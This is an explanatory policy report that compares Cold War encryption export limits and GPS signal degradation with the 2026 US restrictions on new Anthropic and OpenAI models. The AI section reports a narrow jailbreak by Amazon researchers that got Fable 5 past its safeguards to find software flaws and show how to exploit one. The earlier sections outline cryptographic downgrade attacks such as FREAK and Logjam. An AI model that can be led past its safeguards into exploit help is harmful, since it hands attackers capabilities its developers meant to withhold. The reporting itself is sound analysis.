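The NSA helped to strengthen DES against clever attacks but wanted it to be weaker against crude ones. According to an encyclopedia article in SolarSPELL, an offline library, it tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

*number of keys = 2^(length in bits)*

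Someone without the key can always try every possibility. Engineers had been designing machines for this on paper since the mid-1970s, as May recounts in *Cyphernomicon*. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the key to a contest message in 56 hours, after trying roughly a quarter of them. At that speed, trying every key would take:

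| Key length | Where it appeared | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export versions of American software | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | The NSA's preference for DES | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 9 days |
| 64 bits | IBM's original plan | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | Skipjack, the cipher in the Clipper chip | 430,000 years |

A limit on key length gives a rich agency a head start. If the price of computing halves every eighteen months, an agency willing to spend a hundred times as much as the foundation could have built an equivalent machine about ten years earlier. Whether the NSA did so is secret. But a fixed limit gets weaker every year, and by 1998 a modest charity could break keys that supposedly only governments could break.

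Foreign customers got keys much shorter than 56 bits. American law treated encryption as a munition until the end of 1996, and for much of the 1990s software companies could get quick export permission only for products with 40-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans 128-bit keys and everyone else 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the key to a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. By January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student, Ian Goldberg, could find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

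In an unusual compromise, the export version of Lotus Notes, an office program, used 64-bit keys from 1996 but sent 24 of the bits with each message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to guess only the other 40 bits, while everyone else had to guess all 64. Swedish journalists reported in 1997 that their country's members of parliament and tax officials were relying on this version.

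The stronger versions still spread abroad. Export law did not cover printed books, so in 1997 European volunteers scanned a printed copy of the source code for PGP, an American email encryption program, and produced an international edition as strong as the original.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered the public strong encryption that the government could decrypt. The Clipper chip, meant for telephones, used the NSA's secret cipher Skipjack, which had 80-bit keys and about 16 million times as many possible keys as DES. With every call, the chip also sent the key to the conversation in encrypted form. To decrypt that key, investigators needed a second key unique to the chip, and two government agencies each held half of this second key.

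Because Skipjack was secret, the government allowed it only in tamper-resistant hardware, which also stopped people from writing a version without the extra field. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found that the receiving chip checked the field with a code only 16 bits long. The code had just 65,536 possible values, so he could try fake fields until the chip accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average. A criminal could have used this method to encrypt messages with the NSA's cipher without giving the government access to them.

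Hardly anyone bought Clipper telephones. Foreign customers had no reason to want one, and people who cared about privacy could download PGP. The plan might have worked if the government had been the only source of strong encryption, but by 1993 it no longer was.

### Weak keys that outlived the rule

Engineers built both strong and weak encryption into the protocol that secures web connections, so that servers and browsers could connect whether they ran American or export software. When the government dropped the restriction in 2000, many operators left the weak option switched on, although nobody was supposed to choose it any more.

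In March 2015 researchers in France and Spain and at Microsoft announced the FREAK attack. The attacker sits between a browser and a website and changes the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-strength encryption. The website replies with a 512-bit public key, the longest of its kind that the old rules allowed. Keys that rely on factoring have to be longer than ordinary ones, because factoring a number is faster than trying every possible key. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the short key although they had not asked for it. The attacker could factor it in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same short key for a long time, so one factorisation exposed many visitors. More than a third of encrypted websites still offered the weak keys, and the researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's site.

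Two months later another team published Logjam, a similar attack on the key-agreement method that Williamson had found at GCHQ and Diffie and Hellman had published. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself rather than in particular browsers. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, and most of those used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

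A restriction meant for foreigners still put Americans visiting American websites at risk fifteen years after it ended. An AI developer that builds a weakened public model and a full one on the same system could make a similar mistake. If some users can switch between the two, an outsider may find a way to switch too.

### How the government came to use public ciphers

By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. American companies complained, like the satellite companies, that they were losing customers to competitors because of the rules. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to export encryption of any key length to most of the world after a single technical review. Exports to countries under embargo remained banned.

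The government's own ciphers became more public at about the same time. NIST held an open competition to replace DES, inviting cryptographers everywhere to attack the candidates. Two Belgians designed the winner, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. In 2003 the government approved AES, which anyone could download, for top secret information, provided the key had at least 192 bits. A blog by Mercury Systems, which makes military electronics, gives the same year for AES's approval in Type 1 equipment.

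The NSA then opened classified work to commercial equipment. Military users wanted modern phones and laptops, but getting Type 1 approval took several years and millions of dollars, according to Military Embedded Systems. A phone could be obsolete by the time it qualified. In 2012 the NSA said its customers increasingly needed to use the market's most modern technology immediately. Its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets them protect classified data with layers of ordinary commercial products, so that a flaw in one layer does not expose the data. NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* promises a working system in "months, not years". Officials make a similar trade-off with government editions of commercial AI models, accepting a product that others can buy because the alternative would be late and expensive.

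The Type 1 tier had fallen behind the public one in everything except security. The same could happen to a secret AI model. If approvals are slow and few people are allowed to improve the software around it, its users may be better off with a recent public release.

The present standard applies to national security systems, which include most Defense Department and intelligence agency computers. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) requires AES with 256-bit keys for all classification levels, along with two new public-key methods, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The public-key methods replace Cocks's factoring method and related ones, which a large quantum computer could break. New purchases must comply from 1 January 2027, and the new algorithms become mandatory by the end of 2031, with some exceptions. In an NSA presentation, *CNSA 2.0 and New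 Security Requirements*, Stern (2026) did not expect major changes to the list of algorithms during the transition.

These systems cannot use a commercial product with its own secret cipher unless the NSA gives written permission. Classified algorithms still exist, though. The NSA has separate guidance for what it calls high-grade equipment, and outsiders cannot tell how much better that equipment is.

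On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged everyone concerned to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). It cited disclosures by AI companies as one reason, though a separate joint statement said recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography (EconoTimes, *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026).

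### Why the leads lasted, and whether AI is similar

Cocks's explanation is that hardly anyone outside government worked on cryptography. Most of the few experts had secret employers. Ellis described them as working in closed communities, where a discovery's value depended on keeping it from adversaries. GCHQ also had no product that used its discovery, so outsiders had nothing to reverse-engineer.

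The lack of a product probably mattered least. DES was public from 1977, and people who distrusted it had good reason to study it. Some worked out several of IBM's design rules from the published tables. Even so, researchers outside IBM and the government took until about 1990 to publish the attack that the rules were meant to prevent. The number of capable people studying ciphers grew in those years. When the NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov needed only months to find an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, though not on the full cipher.

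Officials tried to slow the growth of the field. In 1977 a man named Meyer warned an engineering society that publishing cryptographic research could violate export law. Two journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. Martin Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyers and continued to publish.

AI research is a far larger field than cryptography was in 1973. Thousands of researchers at competing companies in several countries are working on the same problems, and whoever solves one first can make a fortune. A secret employer can stop its own staff from publishing, but GCHQ couldn't stop Diffie and Hellman, who had never worked there. Outside researchers can also study the publicly released models. If ideas were all that mattered, a secret AI lead should last months rather than sixteen years.

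The best argument for a longer lead in AI is that someone who rediscovers how to train a frontier model still needs a data centre to do it, whereas Biham and Shamir could rediscover differential cryptanalysis with pencils and a personal computer. In that respect AI is closer to the satellites, whose high cost protected the government's lead for decades.

IBM's silence is the closest precedent for the NSA's request in 2026 that AI companies pause work on encryption. IBM, a private company, made a discovery, talked to the NSA and said nothing for about twenty years, apparently without being forced to. But it was the only company that had the secret, and it sold computers rather than discoveries. Several AI companies could now make the same discovery, and each would have to trust the others to keep quiet.

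## The deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals

The American government ran both tiers of GPS itself. From 1990 to 2000, its satellites broadcast an accurate signal for the armed forces and a deliberately less accurate one for everyone else. Civilians found a cheap way around the restriction, with help from other government agencies. During the Gulf War, the Pentagon suspended the restriction to help its own troops.

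### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite carries an atomic clock and continually broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver notes when the signal arrives and works out how far away the satellite is:

*distance = speed of light × (time of arrival − time of sending)*

The distance to one satellite places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around it. Three distances narrow this down to two points, one of which is usually far out in space. But the receiver has a cheap clock, and an error of a millionth of a second would make every distance wrong by 300 m. The receiver therefore needs a fourth satellite to work out the correct time as well.

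GPS satellites need very accurate clocks, because a timing error of a billionth of a second changes the measured distance to a satellite by 30 cm. Whoever controls the clocks can make the calculated position wrong for every receiver on Earth by shifting the clocks very slightly.

### Adding the error and removing it

GPS satellites transmit a civilian signal that anyone can use and a military signal that the Pentagon encrypts. The designers expected the civilian signal to be accurate to 100 m and the military one to 10 m, but tests showed a much smaller difference, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). In the late 1970s the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilians to an accuracy of 300 to 500 m. The Pentagon settled on 500 m and relaxed this to 100 m in 1983. To create the gap, it had to degrade a public signal that was already good,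 much as a company selling a weaker version of a secret AI model would have to hold back abilities the model already has.

The Pentagon turned on the feature, called selective availability, on 25 March 1990. One part, dither, constantly varied the timing of the satellites' clocks. The other, epsilon, falsified the position each satellite broadcast for itself. Both followed a coded pattern, so a military receiver with the right key could calculate and subtract the error.

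An error budget from the National Academies, the council's parent body, compares the two kinds of receiver:

| Source of error in the distance to a satellite | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Selective availability | 24.0 m | 0 |
| Delay in the atmosphere | 7.0 m | 0.7 m |
| Ordinary clock and orbit errors | 3.6 m | 3.6 m |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 m | 1.8 m |
| Receiver noise | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
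| Combined | 25.3 m | 4.1 m |
| Horizontal error, 95% of the time | 101 m | 16 m |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. The typical arrangement of satellites doubles this figure, and doubling it again gives the horizontal error, the distance within which about 95% of readings fall. Without the first row, the civilian's combined error is 8 m and the horizontal error is 32 m. The official specifications were close to these estimates: 100 m for civilians with selective availability, about 30 m for civilians without it, and 21 m for the military.

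Civilian GPS accuracy improved more than the government predicted when it stopped degrading the signal in May 2000. According to *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, the government expected accuracy to go from 100 m to 20 m. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that Rob Conley of Overlook Systems measured an error of only 2.8 m in the first few hours. If that is the radius containing half the readings, as is usual for this measure, the radius containing 95% of them would be about 7 m. The measurement came from one receiver on one night, but the Naval Postgraduate School's *GPS Accuracy Levels* also describes horizontal errors of 3 to 5 m as common for both military and civilian users.

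### Differential correction

Even while the degradation was on, a civilian could remove most of the error without a key. The method, differential GPS, requires a reference station, which is a receiver at a spot whose position surveyors have measured precisely. Suppose a boat is 40 km from such a station and both can see the same satellite (the numbers are invented but realistic):

1. The station knows where it is and where the satellite claims to be, so it calculates that the satellite should be 22,000,000 m away.
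2. Going by the timing of the signal, it measures 22,000,031 m. The signal is wrong by 31 m.
3. By radio, it tells everyone in the area to subtract 31 m from their distance to that satellite.
4. The boat has measured 22,015,032 m. It subtracts 31 m and gets 22,015,001 m.
5. The true distance is 22,015,000 m, so the boat's error has fallen from 32 m to 1 m.

The boat does the same for at least three more satellites and then calculates its position. By the rule used for the table, errors of 1 m in the distances give a horizontal error of about 4 m. The government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points* (2000) put the accuracy of differential GPS at 1 to 7 m. A civilian with a correction service could therefore do better than the 21 m specified for a soldier with a key.

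The station does not need to know what caused the error. Its correction works for the boat because a wrong clock on the satellite affects every receiver equally, wherever it is, and because the two signals pass through much the same air. A falsified orbit is slightly harder to correct, since the boat and the station see the satellite from different angles. But the satellite is so far away that little error remains:

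*leftover error ≈ orbit error × distance from the station ÷ distance to the satellite*

If the satellite's broadcast position is wrong by 100 m, the boat's remaining error is at most about 20 cm. The error would be 4.5 m at 1,000 km from the station, so networks covering whole continents sent separate orbit corrections.

Dither did make corrections go out of date quickly. The National Research Council took the error in a distance to accelerate by 0.004 m per second every second. To keep the leftover error below 0.2 m:

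*0.2 = ½ × 0.004 × t², so t = 10 seconds*

Without the degradation, one correction every 22 minutes would be enough. Selective availability forced stations to transmit more often, but sending a short radio message every ten seconds was not very difficult.

By 1995 companies were selling corrections accurate to nearly 1 m in most populated parts of the world. The Coast Guard was setting up radio beacons to send corrections to ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to send them to aircraft by satellite. The Army Corps of Engineers had similar plans, although it is part of the Defense Department, which was adding the error. Taxpayers were paying for both the error and the government's corrections, and the council found that selective availability made the FAA's system more complex and expensive. RAND, a research institute with close ties to the military, suggested in its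 full report, also called *The Global Positioning System* (1995), that the degradation may have driven some users to differential services, which corrected the error.

### The Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, less than five months after selective availability began. American troops were about to fight in a desert with few landmarks, and the Army owned only 500 demonstration receivers, according to *GPS Goes to War* (Dissinger, 2008). One soldier wrote to a manufacturer that navigation there was "an absolute nightmare" and that he needed a receiver by whatever means possible.

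According to AFRC News' *Evolution of GPS*, the Army got special permission to buy commercial GPS receivers. The National Research Council put the Pentagon's purchases at more than 10,000 civilian receivers, and some soldiers bought their own or got them from their families. Crews taped them to vehicles and helicopter instrument panels. Even so, only 3,000 of the 40,000 vehicles in VII Corps, one of the two main American ground formations, had a receiver when the land attack started in February 1991.

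Civilian receivers had no keys, so troops using them would have had the same error as everyone else. The government reduced the error to zero from September 1990 until 1 July 1991. During that time, any Iraqi with a civilian receiver could have had the same accuracy as the troops. The government removed the error again at the start of its operation in Haiti in 1994, also because it had too few military receivers.

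Both times, the United States gave up its accuracy advantage just when it had an opponent to use it against. RAND accepted that degrading the signal could be useful in wartime, but only if American forces did not depend on civilian receivers. Similarly, if only a few soldiers are allowed to use the secret AI models and the rest rely on public ones, restricting the public models in a crisis could also hurt the army.

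### Two studies, two recommendations

The Pentagon had a reasonable case for selective availability. It believed that enemies were much more likely to use the uncorrected civilian signal than differential correction, and that American forces could find and destroy the correction stations or jam their broadcasts.

The National Research Council called selective availability "a strategy that will ultimately fail" and wanted the government to set it to zero at once and remove it after three years. It argued that anyone able to operate a GPS-guided weapon could also set up a reference station, which was cheap, small and took less than an hour to install. A station transmitting at low power in short bursts would be hard to find. Russia's GLONASS satellites were also about to offer the whole world an undegraded signal. And even the degraded GPS signal, accurate to 100 m, was good enough for an enemy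 who wanted to terrorise a city.

RAND had similar doubts about the effectiveness of degrading the signal. GPS would make missiles such as the Scud only 20 to 25% more accurate, and they would get most of that benefit from the degraded signal. Cruise missiles were a greater concern, but differential correction would help them too. RAND simulated 13 modest radio transmitters around Northeast Asia and found that they could cover a large area, especially at night, when the upper atmosphere reflects their signals back to the ground. Some of the transmitters might be in neutral countries, where attacking them would widen a war, or next to hospitals.

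Yet RAND advised the government not to turn selective availability off until it had consulted its allies and demonstrated other ways of denying GPS to an enemy. A shorter summary, *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), also urged the United States not to provide wide-area corrections, which the FAA was planning, until it had such countermeasures.

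The two studies also disagreed about the commercial benefits. The National Research Council cited a forecast that the market for GPS equipment would reach $64 billion by 2004 without selective availability and $42 billion with it. RAND thought falling prices mattered much more to customers than accuracy. Both market forecasts look far too high, since the government estimated the market at about $8 billion in 2000 and expected $16 billion in 2003.

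### Turning it off

In a provision in UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, Congress prohibited selective availability after 1 May 1996 unless the Pentagon submitted a plan that included ways to deny GPS to hostile forces. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) describes a directive that President Clinton approved in March 1996, which stated the government's intention to end the degradation within a decade. The delay would give the armed forces time to prepare, and officials would review every year from 2000 whether to continue the degradation.

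The government decided to end selective availability after only one review. The Pentagon had ordered a plan for ending it in December 1998, according to a White House briefing (2000). In secret memos that the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) has since released, Defense Secretary William Cohen found that selective availability provided "minimal military utility", which the economic and international benefits of better civilian GPS far outweighed. Staff at the National Security Council conceded that the decision was "not risk-free". But the enemy weapons they had feared had not appeared as expected, and the Pentagon had shown that it could block GPS in a single region. These developments roughly met the conditions RAND had set, so the five-year wait had served some purpose.

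Clinton's advisers also hoped to discourage the Europeans from building Galileo, their own satellite navigation system. The National Research Council had suggested in 1995 that ending the degradation might forestall rivals. Europe built Galileo anyway and began offering services in 2016. A likely reason is that ending the degradation left the American military in control of GPS, which, according to RAND's report, worried foreign users more than selective availability itself.

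The degradation stopped shortly after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. Clinton had ordered the Pentagon to keep the ability to restart it, because removing the feature from the satellites would be expensive and an unexpected threat might arise. The government said publicly that it did not intend to use selective availability on the civilian signal again.

Restarting selective availability would have been difficult in any case. People were already using more than four million GPS receivers in 2000, and once the signal improved they could build services that relied on the extra accuracy. Supporters of selective availability had foreseen this and argued for never turning it off for that reason. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) announced that President Bush had agreed in September 2007 to stop buying satellites that could degrade the civilian signal. The next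 generation, GPS III, does not have the feature. The government's page *Selective Availability* explains that this made the policy of 2000 permanent and removed a source of uncertainty for civilian users.

### Jamming in place of degradation

Selective availability degraded the civilian signal everywhere, all the time. The Pentagon replaced it with regional denial, jamming the civilian signal around a battlefield while American forces keep using an encrypted one. A jammer drowns out the faint satellite signal with noise on the same frequency. This also defeats differential correction, because a receiver that cannot pick up the satellite signal has no measurements to correct.

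This plan required better military receivers. The military signal was on two frequencies and the civilian signal on only one, so in principle American forces could jam the civilian frequency and navigate by the other. But most of their receivers found the military signal by locking on to the civilian one first, so jamming could also leave American forces unable to navigate. The National Research Council recommended receivers that could find the military signal directly, and thought troops could learn in less than three years to operate amid jamming. It also wanted to keep the military signal encrypted, which makes it hard for an enemy to fool a military receiver with a false signal.

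In 2005 the United States launched the first satellite with a new military signal, M-code, which receivers can find without the civilian signal. M-code puts most of its power on either side of the civilian signal's frequency, so American forces can jam the civilian signal with less harm to their own navigation.

Jamming can disrupt airliners, ships and ambulances in the area, and to be effective it now has to cover Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems too. But the harm is limited to one region and ends when the jammer is switched off. A government can't cut off a region's access to an open-weight AI model in the same way, because people there can continue to run their own copies. It could order a company to cut off access in the region only if the model runs on the company's computers.

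The satellites' civilian and military signals are now equally accurate, according to *GPS Accuracy*, an official guide. Military receivers can still be slightly more accurate than ordinary civilian ones because they compare two frequencies to work out how much the atmosphere delays the signals, but civilians can buy receivers that do this too. The main military advantage is that the encrypted signals are harder to jam or fake.

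## The American restrictions on new AI models in 2026

From 12 June to early July 2026, the American government decided who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. No country is known to have come closer to a tiered system for AI. The Pentagon could change the GPS signal itself because it owned the satellites, but private companies owned these models, so officials had to rely on an export regulation for Anthropic's and a request for OpenAI's. They held models back for 12 to 19 days. They classified none of the models, but they did classify the method for deciding which future models need special treatment, and they have refused to publish the accompanying rules.

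### Mythos and the spring of 2026

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. In April it announced Mythos and gave it to only a handful of organisations, mostly through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws. The company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. But it released a public version less than three months after the announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

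Mythos alarmed people in Washington. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come there and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought Amodei had frightened people but conceded that the warning had some truth to it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

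NIST, the federal standards agency, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their major new models before and after launch, and more testing agreements followed in May. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the early agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for publishing the results. The White House wanted a broader approach. Anthropic later said it had worked with officials on the new approach for ten weeks up to the end of June, so the talks must have begun around 21 April.

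### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The full text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking and related tasks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
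3. If the model passes, it is a "covered frontier model", and the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other organisations get it.
4. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model before the public does.

Developers do not have to take part. The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

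News reports often described the 30 days as the longest the public would have to wait. But the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves:

*release delay = government's access (up to 30 days) + trusted partners' access (no stated limit)*

The delay could also be zero. Companies need weeks to prepare a finished model for sale anyway, and the government could test it during that time.

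The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that excelled at biology but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The order's main purpose is defence. In it, Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and to create a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the repair of software flaws. Three days later he signed NSPM-11, a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The state would not permanently keep a better model than the public under either document.

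### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

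Amazon researchers then found a narrower way around the safeguards, which got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, but it kept selling its older models.

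Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have gaps of this kind.

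Anthropic also checked whether models weaker than Fable 5 could reproduce the Amazon findings. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tried could show how to exploit the one flaw, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from the previous year.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that hardly anyone in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. If Anthropic and Stamos are right, then at least for the reported flaws, the restriction kept from China only what a Chinese company was already offering. Officials may have feared that a method that worked on easy flaws would also work on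 hard ones. That would have been a better reason, but Lutnick did not give it in the reported parts of his letter.

The administration also objected to what it saw as Anthropic's failure to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge which side is right.

### How the restrictions ended

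On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted.

For a few days, then, some organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could buy the safer Fable 5. This made some sense because officials had vetted the users of Mythos 5, so its refusals mattered less. Fable 5 was for the public, and only its safeguards kept unvetted users from the abilities of Mythos.

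Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. In practice, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests. It blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often, which made the product slightly worse for paying customers than it was before the controls.

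Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to any future model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It will report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, but Anthropic was now committing itself to terms very similar to those of the voluntary framework, which officials finished writing a month later.

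Even after Commerce had lifted the controls, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving more of its American and foreign partners access to Mythos 5. On 1 September, it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

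### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The advantage of such a letter is speed, and Commerce did not consult other departments first. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told a House committee that it did not have to.

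The legal basis for the restrictions was doubtful. Export rules cover the transfer of technology, but someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department itself advised companies that giving people remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the existing law did not cover it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) makes both points and adds that Commerce had never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology.

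Commerce's best argument would probably be distillation, because it lets a foreign company obtain some of the technology just by asking Fable questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy from the same regulations. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but showing the running version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation has become a routine way to build competitive models. Commerce had a stronger case concerning foreign employees who handle the weights themselves.

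The directive was also much broader than the regulation it relied on, which concerns military intelligence services in a short list of countries. Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner in every country. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive overturned. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the case less urgent. A future administration could issue a similar directive, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did.

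### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June. It had shown the model to government officials beforehand, and they asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed and shared the partners' names with the government. About 20 customers got access, all with the administration's approval.

OpenAI said the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. So officials were holding back a model that its maker considered safe enough to sell, and they had published no threshold of their own. OpenAI accepted the limited launch only as a temporary step towards a wider release.

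On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The waiting times for the models were:

| Model | Who had to wait | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | The public, by Anthropic's choice | April | 9 June, when Fable 5 came out | 40 to 69 |
| Mythos 5 | Approved American organisations | 12 June | 26 June, when Commerce exempted them | 14 |
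| Fable 5 | Everyone | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone but about 20 customers | 26 June | 8 July, when officials cleared it | 12 |

Anthropic's voluntary restriction lasted at least twice as long as any the government imposed. The government's delays were also shorter than the weeks companies ordinarily spend preparing a model for sale, but they were disruptive because they came without warning. Anthropic's customers lost a model they had already begun to use, and OpenAI announced its change of plan on launch day.

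### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the order's 1 August deadline. On 4 August White House staff went through it with companies, including the chip designer Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details. Uninvited companies and America's allies had to guess the rules, and the allies did not know whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

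Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because a published hacking test would show adversaries which abilities worry the NSA most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Those reasons don't explain why the rest of the framework is secret, such as how long reviews take or what a company can do if it disagrees. A White House official was blunter, telling TechRadar that even if details are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

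Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August for the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement. It sued four agencies on 1 September, while Congress was deciding whether to renew legal protections for the clearinghouse. It argued in its complaint that the value of the records was "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review (Protect Democracy, 2026).

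The first release came within two weeks. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) described 132 pages of records, nearly all blacked out. He could learn little more than that two senior White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

The government was even less forthcoming on 30 October. It listed 30 more records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page despite having reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The list was still more useful than the September release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that it includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.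 Officials withheld that document, citing protections for classified information, information that another law keeps confidential, and the government's internal deliberations.

The first of these grounds matters most here, because it means the government considers at least part of the framework classified, as well as the tests. The third is a strange one for a finished document that officials went over with companies a few days later.

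On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those steps do not settle which models the companies may sell.

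### The NSA and unreleased models

The order let the NSA decide which models are covered. By December the agency appeared to be doing much more. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

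If VandeHei's account is accurate, it is more important than anything that happened in June. People noticed when Fable 5 disappeared, but they would not know if an unannounced model was withheld. VandeHei did not name the models, say how many there were, or explain what the NSA objected to. A "rejected" model might never reach the public, or it might have come out a month later with better safeguards. His account is plausible, since Anthropic had promised in June to show the government its models early, but it is too vague for estimating how long these delays last.

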